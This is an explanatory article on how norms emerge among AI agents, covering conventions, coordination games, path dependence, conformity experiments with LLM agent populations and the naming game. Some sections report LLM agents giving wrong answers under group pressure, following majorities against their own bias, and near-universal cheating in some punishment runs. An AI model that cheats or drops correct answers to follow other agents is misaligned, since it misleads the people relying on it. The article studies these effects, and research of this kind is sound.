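# Risks of emergent norms among AI agents: path dependence, entrenchment and exclusion

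## What emergent norms are and how they form

An emergent norm is a shared rule of behaviour that no designer wrote and that develops through repeated interactions among agents. Agents are computer programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Many recent ones are LLM agents, which choose their actions using a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text). An agent population is a set of agents that repeatedly meet, in pairs or in groups, in the same kind of situation. They may run on one model or several and may serve different owners.

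Suppose a research institute has a few powerful computers, and each of its teams has an agent to book time on them. Two agents often want the same machine at the same hour, and the institute has given them no order of priority, so they must settle who goes first. If, after some weeks, the agent with the earlier request nearly always goes first, the population has an emergent norm. A different norm could have formed, such as shorter jobs first or lower registration numbers first.

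### Conventions, social norms and designed rules

The philosopher David Lewis published his account of convention in 1969, and it is still arguably the received view in philosophy, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) notes. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when five things hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
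2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would have served on the same condition.

The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. For example, a country that drives on the right could just as well drive on the left. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Critics such as Ken Binmore reject that requirement, and simple learning programs reach shared rules without it. For a program, "expecting" can simply mean that its choice depends on a prediction of what the others will do.

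The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). In a stronger version of the normative expectation, people also believe that those others may punish a breach. How many others are "enough" varies from person to person.

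The booking agents illustrate the difference between a convention and a social norm. If two agents claim the same hour and the clash blocks them both, neither gains by jumping the queue, so "earlier request first" can hold as a plain convention. But if a job finishes twenty minutes early, its agent could hand back the remaining time, which helps the others, or keep the machine in case it proves useful. Self-interest favours keeping it. An agent that hands the time back because the others do so, and because they refuse favours to agents that hoard, is following a social norm.

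Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one acts against the preferences of others and invites reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational agents could keep up a convention without enforcing it. This possibility applies to software, since two programs can coordinate without any disposition to punish.

A designed rule differs from both in that someone with authority over the system writes it, as when the institute installs a scheduler that ranks jobs by deadline.

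Research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies interacting agents, often ignores the first of these distinctions. In *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2022) note that researchers use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably where no punishment is involved, and insist on "norm" only where there are obligations and punishments. They do the same. "Norm" without a qualifier therefore covers both kinds. A common test for whether a norm has emerged, from James Kittock, is that at least 90% of the agents choose the same action.

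### Why several norms can fit one situation

In the booking problem, agents A and B want the same hour, and each can claim it or wait. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B claims | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both claim, the requests clash and neither gets the machine. If both wait, the machine sits idle for the hour. If one claims and the other waits, the first gets the machine at once, a payoff of 2, and the second gets it an hour later, a payoff of 1. This is a coordination game, a situation where agents can match their actions in more than one way for mutual benefit.

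A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. In the cell where A claims and B waits, A's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched to waiting, and B's would fall from 1 to 0 if it switched to claiming. That cell is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is the one where B claims and A waits. The payoffs give no basis for selecting one equilibrium over the other.

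When two agents in a population meet, they need a visible feature to decide which of them plays A's part. The feature could be time of request, job length, registration number or the result of a coin toss. Once all the agents use the same feature, every meeting leads to one of the two good cells, and no agent gains by ignoring the feature alone. There are therefore at least as many possible stable norms as features that both agents can see.

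The game's third equilibrium shows what agents can expect without a norm. Each agent claims at random with probability 2/3, so on average, out of nine meetings, both claim in four, both wait in one, and only the other four succeed. Each agent's expected payoff is 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same numbers for two people choosing between restaurants, and shows that each can expect 3/2 if both follow a single coin toss that both can see. But even a norm that always sends the same agent second gives that agent 1, which is more than it could expect without a norm, so abolishing a bad norm without replacing it can hurt the agents it treats worst.

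Simulations with LLM agents also suggest that norms can reduce conflict. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran agents with conflicting values and preferences in a simulated town. Some were "norm entrepreneurs", which started with their own standards and tried to persuade others to adopt them. In every run, all the agents came to accept some shared standards, and conflicts almost vanished. One habitual smoker gradually accepted a rule against smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of it. Ren and colleagues built the agents with modules for spotting, checking and obeying norms, so the result is better evidence that norms reduce conflict than that they arise unaided. The researchers also argue that norms let people anticipate what a system will do.

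Without a social norm, handing back unused machine time is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by keeping the machine, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to hoard. Bicchieri argues that once a norm exists, an agent with the right expectations prefers to cooperate with others who cooperate. This changes the game into one with two equilibria, one where all agents hand time back and one where all hoard. Cooperation becomes stable, but it can collapse if enough agents stop expecting it.

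*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that norms among LLM agents cannot be inferred from a payoff structure, because instructions and training shape what an agent treats as being at stake. For example, telling a model "you are participating in a public goods game" may trigger associations with that game from its training data. The table above shows which norms could last among agents that pursue those payoffs, but it does not predict what a particular set of LLM agents will do.

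### How norms spread

*A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner et al., 2024) identifies four main ways a norm spreads through a population: learning from interaction, imitation of role models, advice from a leading agent, and reward or punishment.

The simplest way for norms to form is through learning from interaction. Agents meet in pairs, act, see the result, and lean towards whatever has worked. In one standard model, fictitious play, each agent counts what its partners did in the past and picks the best reply. For example, if the agent with the later request has seen earlier requesters claim the hour in 70% of such meetings, claiming would bring it 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average and waiting would bring 0.7, so it waits. The tipping point in this game is two thirds, and the later agent does better to wait whenever earlier requesters claim more often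 than that. Its waiting makes claiming more rewarding for earlier requesters, who then claim more often. This effect, in which a behaviour's current popularity changes how likely agents are to adopt it next, is called feedback.

Agents can still learn different rules from the same history. If the earlier request was also the shorter job in the first ten meetings, some agents may learn "earlier first" and others "shorter first", and they will clash the first time the earlier request is the longer job. The economist Robert Sugden raised this as a general objection to learning models, which assume that agents already agree on which patterns to carry forward. Sugden concludes that salience, the quality that makes one option stand out, must be part of the explanation. Brian Skyrms holds that chance in the starting mix is enough without it.

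Imitation needs less experience. An agent looks for others with good results or a good reputation and copies them, though in many models it can also refuse to. Selection can have the same effect without any copying. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called Evolutionary Agent, in which agents that conform better to current norms have higher fitness and are more likely to reproduce, so their strategies spread. Both imitation and selection can spread behaviour that did not cause an agent's success. For example, if agent 1 does well because low numbers go first, agent 40 gains nothing by acting like it.

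Norms can form through advice from a leading agent, which gathers reports from the other agents, adjusts the group's rule and sends it back to them. Cordova and colleagues describe a version in which supervisors compile their subordinates' experience and return suggestions. This produced norms faster than arrangements without supervisors, but a supervisor's mistake reaches everyone at once.

Punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent would rather leave the job to someone else. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a rule that those who fail to punish should be punished too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this only moves the problem up a level, since the metanorm also needs enforcing. Experiments with LLM agents give this worry some support. *In Search of Machine Normativity* summarises work by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024),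 who found that LLM agents could develop metanorms. But when prompts made the agents very bold and very vengeful, two out of ten runs ended in almost universal cheating, and agents punished those who had punished cheats, apparently because they took such punishment for a breach of order. In another experiment the paper summarises, agents running on Claude punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

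Punishment can also be hard to interpret. People often punish with silence, avoidance or exclusion, which don't show the offender which rule they broke. According to *Reading the Room* (2026), learning an arbitrary rule from such signals alone is especially hard for language models. For example, a booking agent that gets no reply may have used the wrong format, asked too early, or broken some other rule it has no way of discovering.

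### Prescribed, emergent and hybrid norms

*Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) distinguishes norms that come from the top down, through an authority, from those that come from the bottom up, through the population. Cordova and colleagues add a hybrid approach combining the two. In the institute, a fixed scheduler would be a prescribed norm, while "earlier request first" would be emergent if the agents reached it on their own. In a hybrid approach, an observer program might detect clashes and propose rules, which the agents could adopt or ignore. Cordova and colleagues class 27 of the 39 studies in their review as emergent and 12 as hybrid, having excluded work on purely pre-established norms.

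Prescribed norms are clear and stable, but they work badly in situations their author did not foresee. Emergent norms adapt, but they also fragment, because parts of a network settle on their own rules and agents may be unsure which rule prevails. Emergent norms are also harder to correct. An administrator can rewrite a prescribed norm, such as a rule in a scheduler, in an afternoon, but an emergent norm has no text to edit, and nobody may have noticed that it exists.

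Interaction alone does not guarantee that a norm will form. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social platform where millions of AI agents, and only AI agents, post, comment and vote. Despite heavy activity, it found no robust sign of socialization, meaning that agents adapt their behaviour because of sustained contact with one another. Moltbook's agents had little they needed to agree on, unlike two programs that want to use the same machine at the same time, so the finding may apply more to open-ended conversation than to shared resources.

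### Four faults in a booking norm

A norm can serve a population badly in one respect even if it serves it well in most others. The booking agents example shows how four faults differ.

An inefficient norm leaves every agent worse off than another norm the same population could sustain. Suppose all the agents book in one-hour blocks, toss a coin for the order, and spend the first ten minutes of each block loading data. They get 50 useful minutes per hour. With two-hour blocks they would get 110 minutes out of 120, or 55 per hour. But if only one agent books two hours, its second hour conflicts with the next agent, which arrives on the hour as usual. The one-hour norm could therefore last for years, even though it favours no agent and excludes none.

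Turn-taking is fair and avoids that waste. Whoever waited last time goes first this time, so each agent averages 3/2. But the rule is unstable because it depends on both agents having the same record of their last meeting. After one lost message, both may claim or both may wait, and the rule has no way to bring their records back into agreement.

"Lower registration number first" does not have this problem. Numbers do not change, every hour gets used, and an agent with a high number that tries to claim anyway receives 0 instead of 1. Agent number 1 receives 2 at every meeting and the agent with the highest number receives 1, for no reason connected with their work. The norm is therefore unequal, but it is not inefficient, because any other order would leave agent number 1 worse off, and it does not exclude, because the last agent still gets its hour. An unequal norm is also not necessarily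 unjust. Few people would object to a norm that let urgent medical jobs go first, though it would be unequal too.

The last fault is that a norm can exclude agents that don't follow it. Suppose the established agents take fair turns on a machine by a robust method, but answer only requests in one message format. A newcomer that uses another format gets no reply and no machine time. All agents that use the format are treated equally, and the established agents lose nothing by the newcomer's exclusion. They may not be punishing the newcomer, only failing to recognise its messages. A translator would fix that, but it wouldn't help if they were ignoring the newcomer on purpose.

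### Where the list of risks comes from

These faults follow a list in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a report from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin. According to the report, emergent norms may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, depending on feedback and starting conditions. Without oversight, a system may show path dependence (the final norm depends on the starting state or on early chance events), entrenchment (a norm persists after its cause has gone or a better norm has become available), or the unintended exclusion of agents that do not conform. Where norms govern access to shared resources, the report adds the risks of implicit hierarchies and discrimination that is hard to see.

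Darius and colleagues cite no source for these sentences, which serve as background to an imagined scenario about AI agents in welfare administration. Later in the report, they credit Cordova and colleagues with part of the idea, namely path-dependent rule systems and "normative lock-in". The review gives little support for that. It does not discuss path dependence, lock-in, implicit hierarchy or discrimination among agents. The closest passage describes self-reinforcing clusters, which are groups of agents whose local norm blocks the spread of a wider one.

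The review gives more support for other items on the list. It discusses fragmentation and confusion over which norm prevails, both of which relate to instability. Inefficiency appears in one study where an authority replaces suboptimal norms. The review also mentions exclusion, but as a punishment in human societies, and its remark that norms may come to seem unfair when values conflict is also about people. Most of the studies it covers examine simple learning or rule-following programs rather than LLM agents.

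The list is therefore largely an inference by Darius and colleagues, though a reasonable one, because human societies supply precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites discriminatory norms against women and minorities as examples of harmful or inefficient norms that people keep up, and reports Bicchieri's point that inefficiency alone is not enough to end a norm. Finding out whether populations of AI agents behave the same way takes formal models and experiments on the agents themselves.

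## Path dependence: how the starting point decides which norm wins

Path dependence is the first risk that Darius and colleagues name for systems without oversight. It means that a population's starting state or early chance events decide its final norm. If the booking agents happen to settle their first few clashes in favour of the earlier request, and they tend to repeat what has worked, those clashes may decide how they share the machines for years.

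### Three claims under one name

Writers use "path dependence" for claims of different strength. The weakest is that what happens today depends on what happened yesterday. A stronger claim is that small early events can decide which result a group reaches in the long run. The strongest adds that this result can be worse than another the group could have reached.

In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) separates the weakest form of path dependence from stronger ones. A process is outcome-dependent, the weakest form, when earlier results, or simply the date, influence what happens next. It is equilibrium-dependent when earlier results influence how often each outcome occurs in the long run, and only this kind of dependence bears on which norm wins. Page's example of the first without the second is early Stuart England, where men took turns in elected office. Who held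 a seat depended on who had held it before, yet in the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. The same is true of two booking agents that take turns. Who goes first today depends on who went first yesterday, but each agent goes first half the time, whatever happened at the start.

Page also distinguishes early chance events from sensitivity to initial conditions. Sensitivity is a property of deterministic systems, where the same start always leads to the same outcome but a tiny change in the start can lead to a different one. Where chance plays a part, two populations with identical starts can end differently. An administrator can set the agents' initial behaviour through their instructions but cannot control which two agents clash first.

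### Urns and increasing returns

The standard model of early chance events is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball, which stands for "earlier request first", and one blue ball, which stands for "shorter job first". Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if the second is also red, to 3/4.

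The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, because each new ball makes less difference to a fuller urn. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. When the first draw is red, red ends up with the majority in three runs out of four. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, a red first draw leads to a red majority in only 54% of runs, because early draws barely change the mix when the urn already holds many balls.

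Page points out that the order of events makes no difference. The sequences red-red-blue, red-blue-red and blue-red-red each have a probability of 1/12, and each leaves three red balls and two blue. Page calls this "phat" dependence, rearranging the letters of "path", because only the counts matter.

The urn's drawback as a model of conventions is that it usually ends with a mixture. By Kittock's 90% test, a norm would emerge in only one run in five. Stronger feedback produces a clear winner. In the 1980s, the economist Brian Arthur studied such feedback as "increasing returns", where a choice becomes more beneficial as more others make it.

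Suppose agents join the institute one at a time, and each permanently picks message format A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. An agent gains 3 points for using its preferred format, plus 1 point for every agent already using the format it picks. At first each agent follows its own preference, so the lead of one format over the other changes at random. Once either format leads by four, every later agent does better by picking it, even agents that prefer the other format. This takes 16 arrivals on average, and only the order of arrival decides which format wins.

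Paul David, another economist, used the QWERTY keyboard as an example in 1985. In his account, nobody trained on the rival Dvorak layout because Dvorak machines were hard to find, and they were hard to find because nobody trained on them. An economic history encyclopedia article, also called *Path Dependence*, lists David's three conditions for such cases: components that must fit together, increasing returns to a common technique, and investments that are costly to undo. Railways meet all three, and new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when engineers favoured another.

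Software seems not to meet the last condition, since a program can change its message format far more easily than a railway can move its tracks. But David later extended the argument to institutions. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the information channels and codes that organisations need with durable capital assets. It also argues that shared historical experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction. An agent that predicts its partners' behaviour from past interactions has expectations of this kind. Changing its own behaviour would take no effort, but the agent would do worse if its partners did not change too.

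Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter, because constraints can have the same effect. In the United States, wage controls during the Second World War stopped employers from raising pay but not from offering health benefits. More and more employers then offered them, and a health system developed that catered to firms rather than individuals.

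### When the result counts as worse

These models don't imply that the winning option is a bad one. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that writers often treat support for weaker claims about path dependence as support for the strongest. Their example is the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. If the formats were equally good, an arbitrary early lead could fix the market on VHS and do no harm. If Beta later proved better and nobody could have foreseen it, people might regret choosing VHS, but the choice was right given what they knew. The market made a real error, which Liebowitz and Margolis call remediable, only if people knew that Beta was better and had a feasible way to get it. They deny that VHS was inferior.

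Liebowitz and Margolis expect remediable errors to be rare. People who lose from a bad standard have a reason to look for a better arrangement, and keeping the standard is not wasteful if the losses from switching would exceed the gains. They also doubt the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. David had repeated a claim that typists recover the cost of retraining on Dvorak within ten days of starting. If true, this would make QWERTY a remediable error, but Liebowitz and Margolis had argued in an earlier article that the case was highly problematic.

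Their test is stricter than the definition of an inefficient norm, which compares two norms once each is in place and leaves out the resources needed to switch between them. Their test also requires somebody to know about the loss. If booking agents waste ten minutes of every hour and nobody notices, Liebowitz and Margolis would call the result regrettable rather than inefficient, although the institute loses just as much machine time.

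### A law of conformity for LLM agents

Urns and keyboards show that path dependence is possible, but not how strongly LLM agents follow one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and a few were harmless, such as "pizza" and "pasta". The researchers showed a model a list of all the other agents with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They then varied the split in the list. Almost all the combinations of model and pair fitted one formula:

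P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion, A, over the second, B. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The other symbols mean the following:

- m is the majority's lead, the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split, 1 if all support A, and −0.6 if 20% support A and 80% support B.
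- β is conformity strength. At β = 0 agents choose at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they follow the majority.
- h is the agents' own bias. It is positive if they lean towards A and negative if they lean towards B.

An agent is equally likely to pick either option when m = −h, so a bias of h = 0.2 exactly cancels a 60–40 majority for B.

The same formula describes the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. In the magnet, β is the inverse temperature and h is an external magnetic field.

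The formula also shows when the starting point can decide the outcome. Agents choose one at a time, so the share supporting A tends to rise whenever P(m) is greater than the present share, which is (1 + m)/2, and to fall whenever it is smaller. The population comes to rest where the two are equal, which gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

When both sides are plotted against m, the left side is a straight line with slope 1 and the right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the two cross once, and the population ends in the same place from any start. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable outcomes, one with a majority for A and one with a majority for B. The middle crossing is a tipping point that separates the basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to each outcome.

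A larger bias shifts the S-curve sideways, until the tipping point and the outcome that the agents disfavour merge and vanish. At that moment the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope. The curve's slope where they meet is β(1 − m²), and it equals 1 when m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this value back into the equation gives the largest bias at which two stable outcomes exist:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

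where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The limit is about 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3. The more strongly agents conform, the stronger the bias that a majority can override.

The table shows the chance that the next agent picks A when β = 2, for two biases towards A, one below the limit and one above it.

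| Present support for A | m | Chance of A if h = 0.2 | Chance of A if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 77% |
| 35% | −0.3 | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | −0.6 | 17% | 23% |
| 10% | −0.8 | 8% | 12% |
| 5% | −0.9 | 6% | 8% |

With h = 0.3, the chance of picking A is always higher than A's present support, so A gains ground from every starting point and wins. With h = 0.2, A gains ground from 35% support but loses ground from 20%. The tipping point is m = −0.43, so if about 72% or more of the agents start with B, the population settles at about 94% support for B, even though every agent leans towards A. The h = 0.3 case also supports Page's point that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, since those agents follow the majority as strongly as those with h = 0.2, yet their starting point doesn't affect the outcome.

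The formula guarantees two permanent outcomes only in an infinitely large population. In a finite one, a run of unlikely choices will eventually carry the agents back over the tipping point. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, this takes roughly 150 rounds on average for 50 agents, where a round is one choice per agent, and billions of rounds for 500 agents. De Marzo and colleagues call such states metastable because they last a very long time but not forever.

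### Fifty agents, seven starting points

De Marzo and colleagues then ran populations of 50 agents, all on the same model. They fixed how many agents began with each opinion, then had randomly chosen agents update one at a time. They ran this 25 times for each of seven starting points. The agents kept no memory of earlier rounds and did not see their own current opinion. At every step the researchers gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list so that neither reputation nor position could affect the result.

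Agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, settled on either "gender self-identification" or "biological sex classification", depending partly on how many began with each opinion. From an even split, they consistently converged on self-identification. When between 70% and 80% began with biological sex classification, chance decided the outcome, since runs with the same model, prompt and starting split ended with opposite opinions. When 90% began with it, virtually all runs ended with it.

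Other combinations of model and question had only one outcome. With "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", Gemma agents returned to renewable energy even from a very large majority for fossil fuels. With the gender pair, agents on Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B also converged on the first opinion from every starting point. Whether a population is prone to path dependence therefore depends on both the model and the question.

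To estimate how often a pair of opinions has two possible outcomes, De Marzo and colleagues compared each fitted β and h with the limit h_c. More than 60% of the pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The last two are small models, and the researchers ran Gemini with its thinking turned off and GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting, so the figures may not hold for larger models or for models that reason before they answer.

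The researchers calculated these shares from the formula instead of running every pair. To check the formula, they drew 20 random pairs for each model and ran each pair ten times, with 95% of the agents starting on the option they disfavoured. The limit correctly separated the pairs that stayed on that option from those that returned to the favoured one. This is good evidence that the formula predicts which majorities can last, but the test began from a very lopsided split. In a pair "at risk", a bad majority would survive if it arose, but something else has to create it, such as an earlier version of the model with a different bias, or outsiders. De Marzo and colleagues also created such majorities with stubborn agents that they later removed.

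The researchers call these outcomes "collective misalignment", meaning that a population has settled on a norm that goes against its own bias, whether or not the result is harmful. The term covers a group of agents that leans towards pasta but settles on pizza, as well as a group that a majority steered away from a harmful preference.

The S-shape held at three settings of the models' randomness and under five wordings of the prompt, but the wording changed β and h somewhat. A pair near the limit could have two outcomes under one prompt and only one under another. An operator could therefore unknowingly add or remove path dependence by rewording an instruction. Mixing models might not help much, because most of the nine models tended to lean the same way on the same topics.

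De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because larger models in a family tended to conform more strongly. The difference was large only in Qwen2.5, one of the three families they compared.

### Group size and weak majorities

In an earlier experiment, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed the agents' bias to study conformity by itself (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, Science Advances, 2026). They tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. The two options were random letters, and each began with half of the agents. With the bias h close to zero and an even start, only early chance can decide which letter wins.

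Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that groups of 50 agents reached full agreement when they ran on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, but never when they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most models, conformity weakened as groups grew, until the agents could no longer reach agreement in practice. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives this limit as around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, roughly 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000, possibly more, for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest tested.

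Complete agreement requires more than β > 1. Even in a unanimous group, each agent has a chance of about e^(−2β) of picking the other option when its turn comes. In a group of N agents, fewer than one dissents on average only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Path dependence requires only a lasting majority, which a large group can have without agreeing completely.

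Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the size limit reflects how well models perceive weak majorities in a long list. The formula doesn't include group size, so if β stayed above 1, a majority could last in a group of any size. Itkin repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models. All followed a 75–25 majority perfectly at every size, but GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B became worse at following narrow majorities as group size increased, and their β declined. β stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities without error. When Itkin added the totals for each option to the prompt, GPT-4o's β no longer declined.

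The last result is the best evidence for the argument, because the social choice stayed the same and only the counting became easier. A further check, in which Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, is harder to interpret. The answers showed no decline with group size, which Itkin takes as support. But if GPT-4o was working from the list alone, the result counts against the argument, because the model could then detect weak majorities in long lists and did not follow them when choosing. Itkin's size limits also differ widely from the published ones, with about 900 agents for GPT-4o instead of 80. Itkin does not claim to match them, and part of the gap comes from treating β = 1 as the threshold.

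If Itkin is right, group size offers little protection against lock-in. Newer models count better, and they don't need to count at all when a system displays totals. A shared directory that lists "format A: 412 agents, format B: 388" would let a narrow early lead influence every newcomer. The May 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues fits this view. They tested groups of 20 to 500 agents on three newer models. As the groups grew, β stayed level or rose and the bias tended to shrink, which makes two outcomes more likely. Chance does matter less in larger groups, however. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, reports that larger populations became more predictable in experiments.

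### From the experiments to working systems

The agents in both De Marzo studies had no memory, no stakes and no reasons on which to base a choice, and they could see what every other agent chose. Working agents differ in all four ways, and some of these differences have opposite effects.

The starting point seems to matter less when agents exchange reasons, at least where a correct answer exists. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of LLM agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Communication made the groups more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. Learning what a group answered, without hearing its reasons, can have the opposite effect. In a study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, described by Dolan, models judged simple pictures, such as which of two lines matched a third.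 They were always right when alone, but sometimes answered wrongly after being told that a group had given the wrong answer. This happened more often when the group was said to consist of "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots".

The agents in Zou's study could pass on arguments, while those in the picture test saw only an answer without reasons. A pure convention has no correct answer to argue for. An agent can explain why two-hour blocks waste less time than one-hour blocks, but not why earlier requests should beat lower registration numbers if both rules work equally well. The results on conformity without argument should therefore apply best to arbitrary rules. On political questions, which also lack an agreed answer, the groups in Zou's study often drifted to the right, and a model based only on their initial opinions predicted how individual agents would move. This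 is some evidence that starting points still matter when agents talk.

Giordano De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards "would be expected to make coordination easier rather than harder". This is plausible for the booking agents, which lose machine time whenever they fail to match. Easier coordination would mean a higher β, so either norm could win under a wider range of conditions. But if the payoffs also favour one norm, they act like a larger h and can leave that norm as the only possible winner. The experiments did not test either effect.

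Memory probably makes an early lead harder to undo. In the experiments, only the present split mattered, not how the majority arose. An agent that counts past meetings is more like the urn, where each new event weighs less than the last. Suppose a booking agent waits as long as the earlier requester claimed the hour in at least two thirds of the meetings it remembers. If it remembers 9 such claims in 10 meetings, four meetings in a row without one will change its behaviour, but if it remembers 90 in 100, it takes 36.

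A written record can preserve a norm even when the agents forget their earlier choices. ScienceAlert gives the hypothetical example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. Each use makes the function more common in the code that the next agent sees. The agents don't need to meet repeatedly or want to agree for this to happen.

Visibility matters mainly because it affects whether the formula applies at all. The formula uses a single number, m, because it assumes that all the agents see the same split. Itkin finds that such one-number models become more accurate as a population grows if everyone reacts to one shared signal, such as a site-wide ranking, but not if agents react to their own community or neighbours. The booking agents mostly see their own meetings. In a population split 72–28, an agent that observes five random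 choices has about a one in seven chance of seeing a majority for the less popular option. Some agents will then follow the less popular option, and different parts of a network may settle on different norms.

Partial visibility also means that the apparent majority may not be the real one. Agents respond to the split they observe, so a minority that posts more often, or that a ranking algorithm promotes, can look larger than it is. De Marzo and colleagues note that such a group could push a population over its tipping point even if its actual share were too small to do so. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, supporters of B would need to make up 72% of what the other agents see, whatever their actual share.

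## Collective bias: norms that no single agent prefers

In the conformity experiments, a population usually settled against its members' own bias only if a large majority had started on the other side. Populations can also settle against their members' bias without a starting majority. Collective bias is a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than you would expect from its members' individual preferences.

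Suppose the institute wipes its booking agents' memories and restarts them 100 times. Tested alone, each agent picks message format A half the time. If early chance events decide the winner, A should win about 50 of the 100 runs. If A wins 90, the population has a collective bias towards A, and the skew will return whenever someone repeats the experiment. Chance still affects the outcome, since ten runs end with B.

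### The naming game

The main evidence comes from the naming game, a model of how a group comes to share a word without a dictionary or a leader. In the standard version, which dates from 2006, each agent keeps a list of words that is empty at first. Each meeting has four steps:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer.
2. The speaker sends a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
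3. If the hearer's list contains the word, both agents delete every other word they have.
4. If it does not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

For example, if the speaker's list is "dax, blip" and the hearer's is "dax, wug", sending "dax" leaves both with "dax" alone, and sending "blip" leaves the hearer with three words. Words multiply at first, then spread, and finally one displaces the rest. The rules are the same for every word, so each has the same chance of displacing the others.

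Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a version of the game with LLM agents. In each run, 24 agents on the same model met in random pairs, and both agents picked a name at the same time from a list of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five meetings and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention a population, and agents got no reward for agreement beyond the pair. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every meeting so that position would not favour any letter.

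Agents that pick at random from ten names match in one meeting out of ten and lose 35 points per meeting on average. But populations running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed on one name by about round 15, where a round has enough meetings for each agent to take part at least once on average. Populations running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

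*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran the game on a wider range of models. The standard naming game takes a median of 2,076 meetings to reach agreement. Every model that reached agreement was at least twice as fast, and the fastest was 28 times as fast. Agreement was common among the LLM agents, but two models formed no convention.

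### How unbiased agents become biased

The same letters won more often than chance could explain, and the favourites differed between models. Individual bias explained part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, "A" always won, because agents with no memory overwhelmingly picked it. But with ten letters that did not include "A", populations of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 still favoured particular letters, even though statistical tests found no significant preference in single agents.

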